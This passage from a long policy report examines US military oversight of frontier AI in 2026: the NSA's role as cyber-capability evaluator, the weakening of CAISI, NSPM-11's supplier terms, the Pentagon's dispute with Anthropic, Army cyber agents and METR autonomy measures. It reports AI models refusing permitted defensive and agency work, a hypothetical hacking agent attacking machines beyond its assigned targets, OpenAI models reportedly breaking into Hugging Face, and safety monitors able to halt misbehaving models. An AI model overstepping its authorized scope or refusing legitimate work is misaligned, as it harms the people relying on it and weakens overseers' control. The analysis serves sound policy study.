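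The index also suggests how the government chooses partners. Officials said they withheld the partners' names because they drew them from confidential customer lists. A company's existing customers may therefore have the best chance of early access. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warned about this kind of selection and recommended that NIST publish criteria that rule out choosing partners based on a commercial relationship with the developer. It cited an earlier CISA program that never published its membership criteria and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies.

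### The NSA as judge and customer

The NSA's role as an evaluator creates a conflict of interest because the agency also has its own uses for the models. Its wish for access is not itself a conflict, since any evaluator needs access to a model to test it. In late August, Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, asked for access to "all the models" and immediately added, "we're going to take advantage of that". Kosiba described many conversations with leading developers but did not disclose whether any of them had given the agency an unreleased model.

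The NSA's interest in access gives it a reason to set the threshold low, because a lower threshold would cover more models and the agency could ask for all of them early. A safety official worried about missing a dangerous model would also set it low.

After a model becomes covered, however, the NSA's interests may differ from the public's in at least three ways:

- **The 30 days:** For up to a month, the government may be the only outside user of a model that can find unknown software flaws. Software makers and hospitals would want it as soon as possible, but the NSA may prefer some flaws to stay open. The order also makes the NSA an adviser to a new clearinghouse that decides which flaws to fix first.
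- **Sharing the results:** A developer that learned of an unexpected ability could strengthen the safeguards on its public version. The NSA might prefer to keep the ability secret, and the order requires sharing only "as appropriate".
- **The content of the test:** If the NSA chose tasks that resembled its own operations, the test would also rank the models by their usefulness to the agency. A danger evaluation could then serve as an acceptance test without any change to its wording.

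There is no public evidence that the NSA has acted on any of these interests, but most such evidence would be classified. The seven-page framework's conditions on government use could remove much of the problem, for instance if they limited the NSA to testing during the 30 days.

The Federation of American Scientists objects to concentrating this power in the NSA, even if the agency acts in good faith. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake when the NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The agency could label a harmless model dangerous, which would delay the developer and waste the government's time, or it could miss a dangerous one. Developers cannot examine the tests or check whether officials treat every company alike, so some may decline to take part. For major weapons, the Pentagon avoids part of this problem by keeping its testing office separate from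 the program that buys them.

### What happened to the civilian evaluator

A separate evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, already had arrangements to test new models before release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

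CAISI also published research, including reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from the small news site The Standing, reports that CAISI has published more than 40 evaluations. The number made public may be lower, since developers often submit unreleased models in confidence.

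A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. The Standing identifies Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The order does not mention CAISI, so nothing in it requires the pause.

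On June 26, Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. Budd asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible", to publish it. Budd argued mainly from competition with China, saying that public findings help American researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Budd did not object to the NSA's role and thought the agency and CAISI should work together.

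CAISI has since become weaker. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in August after about three months (The Next Web, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The previous director had lasted only days. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the unit still had no permanent leader and was not publishing. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office.

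This takes away the unit's independence as an evaluator in appointments and publication, though companies apparently still submit models to it. Officials could easily change CAISI's role without asking Congress because, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains, no law sets out its responsibilities.

It is less clear that the loss benefits the military. The critics in the Associated Press story worry that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, rather than the military. Others told the news agency that closer ties to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. But the NSA did gain in one respect, because without CAISI's reports, outsiders have no public American evaluation to compare with the agency's secret one.

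### Expertise and secrecy

The best argument for giving the NSA this role is that it knows more about hacking than a small civilian office does. Budd praised its "world-class cybersecurity expertise", which is relevant to the hardest part of the test, judging a model against well-defended networks. AISI could not do this for Mythos Preview, but the NSA's staff attack and defend such networks, so they can probably build a more realistic test. Even the Federation of American Scientists doubts that CAISI could evaluate enough models within 30 days on its current budget.

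But this is mainly an argument for having the NSA's experts design the tests, not for also giving their director the final say or letting the agency use the models for operations while it judges them.

Supporters can also defend the secrecy. A published test soon ends up in training data, which makes scores hard to trust, as with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. It might also show foreign hackers which methods American experts consider most dangerous. These are good reasons to hide the test tasks, but weaker reasons to hide the other things the government keeps secret.

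| What is secret | Reason to keep it secret | Reason to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks | Developers could train on them, and rivals could learn from them | Outsiders could judge whether the tasks are realistic |
| The level of the threshold | A rival could aim for it | Developers could prepare safeguards, and the public would notice if the level moved |
| The result for each model | Criminals could learn which model to use | Customers and defenders would know what they face |
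| The trusted partners | Thieves would know whom to target | Competitors could check whether the choice was fair |
| The text of the framework | It may describe how the government handles unreleased models | Congress could check the limits on the NSA's own use |

Protecting test tasks from developers does not require an intelligence agency or a ban on publishing results. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July NIST, a civilian agency, introduced a platform that grades models on data it does not share. The NSA has a stronger case for secrecy about foreign hackers, because a realistic test might draw on classified knowledge of how they work.

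The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise that would keep the tests classified. Federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would run them in isolated environments and keep full records. For each standard, the centers would report whether the model exceeds the threshold or the result is "undetermined", which is useful when a model has succeeded in, say, five of ten attempts. The NSA director would still make the final decision. The group estimates that the centers could handle 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

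These centers would be independent of AI companies, which do not fund them, but much less independent of the military, since the Defense Department would order and pay for the evaluations and receive the reports. The arrangement could catch technical mistakes by the NSA, and a director who overruled a center would leave a written record. It would not stop the agency from using a covered model for its own operations during the 30 days.

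## The 2026 national security memorandum and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On June 5, 2026, three days after signing Executive Order 14409, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and sets terms for their suppliers. Some of those terms respond to a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was about these safeguards and whether a supplier may insist on any when its customer is the military.

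### From a contract negotiation to a blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. That July it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic's terms already banned both disputed uses, and the Pentagon had still given the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

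The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history, most of it undisputed. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft wording for three months.

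Amodei supported the ban on lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and a mistake could have grave consequences. He supported the surveillance ban because AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

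In January 2026, as part of a new AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept the wording. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

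Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal decision on March 3. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

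### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. Both laws deal with the risk that someone might sabotage or subvert government information systems.

Lin decided the San Francisco case on August 27, almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model after delivery, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque. Lin struck down the label and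 blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. (She noted that the Pentagon had always been free to choose another supplier.)

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because it concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court declined to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that financial harm to one company mattered less than the harm of having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the label two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

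The majority also accepted that safety restrictions could endanger a military operation. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

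On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems despite Anthropic's victory in San Francisco.

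### Limits on use and limits on capability

Anthropic's two bans limited what the customer could do with Claude, whatever the model scored on a test. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. A model too weak to reach any cyber threshold could still help sort through millions of Americans' messages, which Anthropic's terms would have forbidden. A model rated Critical for hacking could attack a foreign military network without violating either ban.

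The ban on autonomous weapons works in the opposite direction to a danger threshold, which tightens restrictions as a model becomes more capable. Amodei objected that Claude was not good enough for the job, so a more reliable model would weaken his objection. Anthropic was in effect telling the Pentagon that Claude did not meet a sensible minimum requirement, and the Pentagon wanted to judge that for itself.

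The dispute is therefore not an example of a dangerous-capability threshold becoming a procurement target. The two sides did not disagree about offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already permitted by January 2026, along with foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. These permissions went further than the exceptions Anthropic had announced in 2024. They also make the NSA's reported interest in using Mythos against foreign networks less surprising, though it is unclear whether the same terms covered Mythos.

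The dispute is more relevant to the claim that military buyers come to see safeguards as defects. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and punished it for keeping two. In court, government lawyers also repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied, but the government presented the refusals as evidence against Anthropic. Katsas raised a similar concern about overly constrained models.

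The Pentagon's main complaint, however, was about authority. Hegseth said that no supplier would hold "veto power" over the department. Michael's memo objected to terms stricter than the law and to what he described as Anthropic's demand for a role in approving operations. Michael later said that Anthropic had suggested in a December meeting that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to a ban. A military could reasonably object to that arrangement even if the bans had no effect on performance. The bans had no technical effect because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude.

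### The safeguards on Claude Gov

The court record also describes the safeguards on Claude Gov, so readers can compare a military model with the public version of Claude and with Mythos Preview.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring | Detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes | Flags risky cyber work without blocking it | Gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene |
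| Anthropic's view of the results | Can act on what it detects | Can follow up on flagged activity | Cannot see the scores |
| Limits on use | The full usage policy | Cybersecurity work only | Fewer limits than the commercial policy, but both disputed bans |

The main difference from Glasswing is that Anthropic could not see the military's risk scores. If an officer misused Claude Gov or the model began to behave strangely, the company would depend on the government to notice and tell it.

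This is good evidence that a military version had a weaker safeguard, but not that demand for capability was the cause. Intelligence agencies do not want a private company reading their prompts, and would probably object even if the model only translated documents. The government could also do the monitoring itself, and its staff might do it well, but they work for the organization using the model.

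Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and the companies that host it test its security and behavior. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests, so the testers are independent of the developer, though the Pentagon is both a tester and the buyer.

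### The terms NSPM-11 sets for suppliers

NSPM-11 directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national security staff "without delay" to ensure "technological overmatch". Overmatch is a military term for an advantage so large that an opponent cannot respond effectively. The memorandum's introduction promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, so this is a superiority-driven program by its stated purpose.

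The memorandum doesn't require any particular score for hacking or autonomy. But the "most advanced" requirement rises every time a company releases a better model, and the best models, such as Astra, often exceed danger thresholds. A buyer who asks for the best model may therefore get one above a danger threshold without mentioning the threshold.

A later section orders agencies to speed up purchases from several suppliers and close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff. A model that a company withholds from everyone does not widen that gap. The wording suggests that the White House was worried about the military falling behind ordinary customers, and preventing that is a more modest aim than having a more dangerous model than anyone else.

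The most important term for safeguards concerns control of a model after delivery. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to:

- prevent the use of an AI system that military or intelligence staff depend on
- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval

It is unclear whether the government's approval would also permit disabling or degrading a system. Read literally, the exception may apply only to modifying one, in which case a supplier could never have the power to switch a system off. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, applies the exception for prior approval to all three actions. This more lenient reading is probably the intended one.

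As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers these companies' work as subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for purposes such as testing or an essential mission, but must report it to the White House within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advises AI companies that agencies will probably turn the policies into contract requirements.

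The memorandum does not include the "all lawful uses" wording that started the dispute. A ban that exists only on paper, as Anthropic's did, arguably does not enable a supplier to prevent anything. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published assessments by former officials Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what uses are acceptable, which Nguyen thinks Congress should do.

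### How a safety duty could conflict with these terms

Suppose a developer sells a hacking agent to a military command in March. In May, tests with better tools show that the model has passed the highest cyber threshold in the developer's safety framework and sometimes attacks machines outside its assigned targets. The developer can immediately restrict the public version, replace it with a safer one or withdraw it. Taking any of these steps with the military version could count as degrading, modifying or preventing the use of a system that soldiers depend on, so the developer would need the government's approval.

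If the command refused, the developer could not apply the safeguards that its own framework requires. It could decline to supply the next model, because nothing in NSPM-11 obliges a company to sell. But if it declined several times, officials might call this a pattern of conduct and end its other contracts, which had nothing to do with the dangerous model.

Some safeguards could conflict with the terms from the first day. NSPM-11 restricts a supplier's capability to interrupt a system, even if the supplier never uses it, and OpenAI's monitor for Astra can pause or end a conversation when the model misbehaves. OpenAI could ask the government to approve the monitor in the contract, or let the government operate it. Either would preserve the safeguard, but under the second option the government would decide when its own tool had become too dangerous to use.

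Delaying a model for safety reasons is less of a problem. "Without delay" is an instruction to agencies and does not entitle them to a model that the developer has not finished testing. But a company that holds back a model might lose its place to a rival in the meantime.

The restriction on suppliers is justified because people may die if a model that plans medical evacuations stops working during a battle, and a commander cannot let that depend on a company's judgment about an unrelated risk. The restriction also covers adversaries who might break in and disable a system. A military could hardly accept a supplier's unlimited right to switch off the software it supplies. A contract could reduce the conflict by specifying in advance what evidence would justify a supplier in restricting its model, who would decide and how the command would get a replacement.

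The restriction may change little for models like Claude Gov, because Anthropic already could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered and could only train a replacement. The restriction matters more for models that run on a company's own computers, where the developer would otherwise keep control. It applies only to companies and adversaries, so it would not have prevented the export controls that cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5.

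### Reliability, control and testing

NSPM-11 also requires the AI systems that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing in a range of circumstances, including unexpected ones. People can shape a steerable system's internal behavior to pursue chosen objectives, and they can monitor a controllable system and correct it when necessary. Agencies must test for security and performance and prioritize research on all four qualities.

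Controllability is the closest of these to a conventional AI safety measure. If testers applied this standard seriously, an agent that went beyond its assigned targets would fail, however good it was at hacking. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to help willing companies protect their models through joint attack exercises, staff vetting and better data center security, which could strengthen the safeguards against theft.

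Like other forms of operator control, the four standards do little to protect outsiders. None of their definitions sets an upper limit on capability or requires extra safeguards when a model reaches a particular level. But the memorandum separately requires AI use to follow the law and makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties.

The previous policy, a 2024 memorandum by President Biden known as NSM-25, came with a list of forbidden uses. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticizes NSPM-11 for repealing NSM-25 without replacing the list or the minimum rules for managing risk. NSPM-11 did order a classified annex and a new governance policy for national security systems, so the June 5 text does not contain all the rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the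 other Council on Foreign Relations assessment, sees more continuity than change between the two memorandums but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry out the new one responsibly.

Nguyen points out that NSPM-11 changes who tests frontier models. Under Biden, developers could voluntarily submit them to NIST. NSPM-11 moves testing inside the national security agencies and makes it part of the contract. This gives testers more power, because the buyer can refuse a model that fails, but makes them less independent of the buyer. The standard TEVV methods are to come from the NSA, which has the leading role in the government's cyber threshold, and from the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies.

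### What agencies have published

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. It allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an AI agent that attacks a foreign network on its own.

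| What NSPM-11 ordered | Deadline | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A revised Directive 3000.09 | September 3 | No known revision |
| A roadmap for advanced computing, including an AI test range | September 3 | No known roadmap |
| Standard TEVV methods | October 3 | No known methods |

The agencies may have finished some of this work in private. The TEVV methods can be classified, and NSPM-11 requires a White House review before publication. Directive 3000.09 has always been public, so a secret revision would be more surprising.

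The delay matters because the directive is the Pentagon's main written policy on one of the two uses that Anthropic refused. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them, while Crowell & Moring thinks the revision could radically change the American approach. The Pentagon has expanded its plans without waiting for the revision. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

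The test range could be the memorandum's most useful contribution to safety, but it depends on money from Congress. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026), published in August, says the range will become "another study" unless it has named people in charge, firm deadlines and real power over purchases. Ondrejka is the chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands and, as he acknowledges, would benefit commercially from a range. He wants the range to test how models cope with poor communications, incomplete intelligence and opponents who adapt. Such tests could reveal failures that a developer's own evaluations miss, though success would still mean helping commanders make better decisions.

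### The companies that replaced Anthropic

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other suppliers' models, and that officials expected to finish by the end of the month. The work already moved included Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system that runs on Palantir software. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

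Michael also said that depending on one model had been a mistake, regardless of what happened with Anthropic. Having several suppliers is sensible protection in case one falls behind or fails, but it also makes each one easier to replace. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work in about six months, so a developer that insists on a safeguard the Pentagon doesn't want can expect to lose the business quickly. However, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes a split within the administration over excluding Anthropic, following remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

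Versions of ChatGPT and Grok tuned for government use arrived on GenAI.mil around the end of August. Little is known about their safeguards, and no known public document explains whether the tuning removed refusals, taught the models military vocabulary, or did both. Hegseth's January order suggests that their contracts allow any lawful use, but the models could still refuse some requests under such contracts. Amodei wrote in an internal memo that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed on with the Pentagon was "safety theater". His claim is weak evidence without a description of how the layer works, because he runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business.

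So far, GenAI.mil seems to give its users less capability than the public has. One official told Vincent that the platform offered no way to build agents or connect the models to other software. The official paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. This account fits the concern in NSPM-11 about a gap between public and government AI, but it is weak evidence about the classified networks, where the tools and restrictions may be quite different.

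The strongest practical case for fewer refusals comes from defensive work. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with commercial AI services. The services' safety controls blocked the work because the team had to submit real attack commands, so the team used a Chinese open-weight model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Ondrejka argues that approved defenders should have full access to American models, with everything they do logged, and that the government should measure how often models refuse approved defensive work, so that refusals count against a model's performance. Ondrejka accepts that logging does not remove the danger, since an intruder could steal a defender's login and an insider could abuse one.

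## Army cyber agents and the testing of autonomy

NSPM-11 calls for the best available models but doesn't specify what they must be able to do. The US Army has been more specific about Project Griffin, a pilot program to buy AI agents that defend its computer networks. The Army's request to industry, published in August 2026, is a useful example of a military requirement for operational autonomy because anyone can compare it with the tests that safety evaluators use.

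### What Project Griffin asks for

The Army's network sensors produce more data than its analysts can follow, and officials expect attackers to use AI to strike faster and more often. Earlier in 2026, fifteen technology companies joined the Pentagon in a war game in which an enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. The system the Army wants, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), would read the sensor data and respond by itself. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, describes what the Army's solicitation and officials asked for:

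- responses to threats that human analysts are too slow to counter
- automatic commands to security tools, such as antivirus software
- low token costs, including after the pilot ends
- the ability to tell real threats from false alarms
- a complete, automatic record of every action
- adjustable settings for how confident the system must be before it responds in a given way
- a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, and a way to undo commands
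- agents that are themselves hard to attack

About half of these are safeguards. Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber work, explained the last one by saying that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would give enemies something new to attack.

The Army has left open how much the agents may do alone. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber advisor, said they would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions. (Directive 3000.09 does not settle them, because it excludes cyber capabilities.)

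More than 100 companies applied, and in October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) puts the combined value of the pilot at $2.6 million. That is far too little to influence how a leading developer trains its models, so with Griffin the Army is buying existing abilities rather than giving developers a reason to create new ones.

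Army officials present the project as defensive, but they also use the language of a superiority-driven program. The colonel in charge said the project would maintain "technological overmatch", the phrase used in NSPM-11. Pugh spoke of expanding "network defense and disruption". Disruption could mean stopping an intruder inside the Army's network or attacking the computers the intruder came from. The first meaning is more likely, since Pugh also mentioned tools to detect, divert and deceive attackers.

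### Army Cyber Command's own agents

Army Cyber Command, which will run Griffin, also builds its own agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, with about a dozen soldiers and civilians, to create agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October the task force had "mapped out" a Cyber Protection Team made entirely of agents, as Lawrence reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). These teams defend military networks and are normally made up of people.

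The agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. People check and retrain them, and gradually let them work on the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". That claim is hard to assess without knowing how many times they have run. As calculated earlier for simulated attacks, a hundred runs without a violation would still be compatible with a true violation rate as high as 3.6%.

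Eubank also said that the agents' guardrails draw on what people have learned about running, defending and "attacking a network". He may have been describing human experience in general, so this does not establish that the task force is building agents for attack. But one of the first jobs on the list is "exploitation", which usually means getting into a system or extracting information from it, and that sounds less purely defensive than the rest.

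### How METR measures autonomy

The best-known measure of operational autonomy comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It has each AI agent attempt the same tasks, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

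The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task must be a single piece of work, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

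*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR estimates that the figure is doubling every 3.6 months. It needed new, harder tasks to measure this because it considered results above 16 hours unreliable on its old ones.

A 50% success rate is alarming in an attacker, who can often try again, but it would make an automated defender useless. Suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. A model with a 27-hour horizon, meaning that it has even odds on a 27-hour task, would have odds of four to one, or 80%, on a task of just under seven hours. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The true figures vary with how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks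 get longer, and METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Even at 99%, a system that handled 10,000 alerts would get about 100 wrong.

METR's time-horizon measure also relies on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

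Models' time horizons appear shorter in developers' own work than benchmark scores suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from models' general benchmark scores with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Models are also weak at judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

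A general who bought agents because of their 27-hour horizon could therefore be disappointed by their performance on a real network, which is poorly documented and contains adversaries. The same uncertainty is less reassuring to a safety official, because agents that fail in half their attempts still succeed in the rest.

### Autonomy and AI research in company frameworks

Anthropic's policy shows how quickly ordinary progress can overtake an autonomy level. In 2024 the company tested models against a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 it set separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level AI research and for dramatically accelerating AI progress. By February 2026 it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level research threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would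 like.

AI would cross Anthropic's current threshold if it doubled the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024. A model that only doubled researchers' productivity would not cross it. The threshold concerns a possible effect of autonomy, so a model could work alone for a week without crossing it.

METR examined how close Anthropic was to such a doubling in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This is close to Anthropic's threshold but not the same, because the comparison period is different and AI was not the only cause.

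Outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Military secrecy might limit the publication of a safety evaluation in much the same way.

Some cyber thresholds also specify a level of autonomy, such as Meta's for attacks on corporate networks and OpenAI's Critical level, which Astra reached. These are more relevant to Army Cyber Command than Anthropic's threshold, because an agent doesn't need to be able to invent better AI to defend a network.

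### Where the requirements and the tests overlap

| What the Army wants | Nearest danger test | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Responses faster than an analyst's | None, since time horizons measure difficulty rather than speed | Different |
| Low token costs | Tests of full ability, which may allow a model up to 100 million tokens | Opposed, because a smaller budget usually reduces performance |
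| Automatic action | Autonomy as part of a cyber threshold | Similar, but the Army's administrators would set limits on the action |
| Telling attacks from false alarms | None | Requires knowledge of attacks, but not the ability to carry one out |
| Agents for every job in a protection team | Time horizons | The closest match, since tracing an intruder through a large network can be one long task |
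| Record of actions, kill switch and undo function | Tests of whether a model stays within its assigned scope | The Army wants safeguards, and the tests show how badly it may need them |
| Agents that are hard to attack | Tests of whether outsiders can manipulate a model | Both reward a safer agent |

IRON's daily work would mostly be many short tasks, so it may not need a long time horizon. A model that could judge an alert in a few seconds, cheaply and almost without error, would suit the Army better than one that could spend a week breaking into a hardened network. Griffin is therefore a poor example of a danger threshold becoming a minimum requirement. The plan for a team of agents is a better example, although Army Cyber Command has not published a required score for the team.

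### Agents that could run a campaign alone

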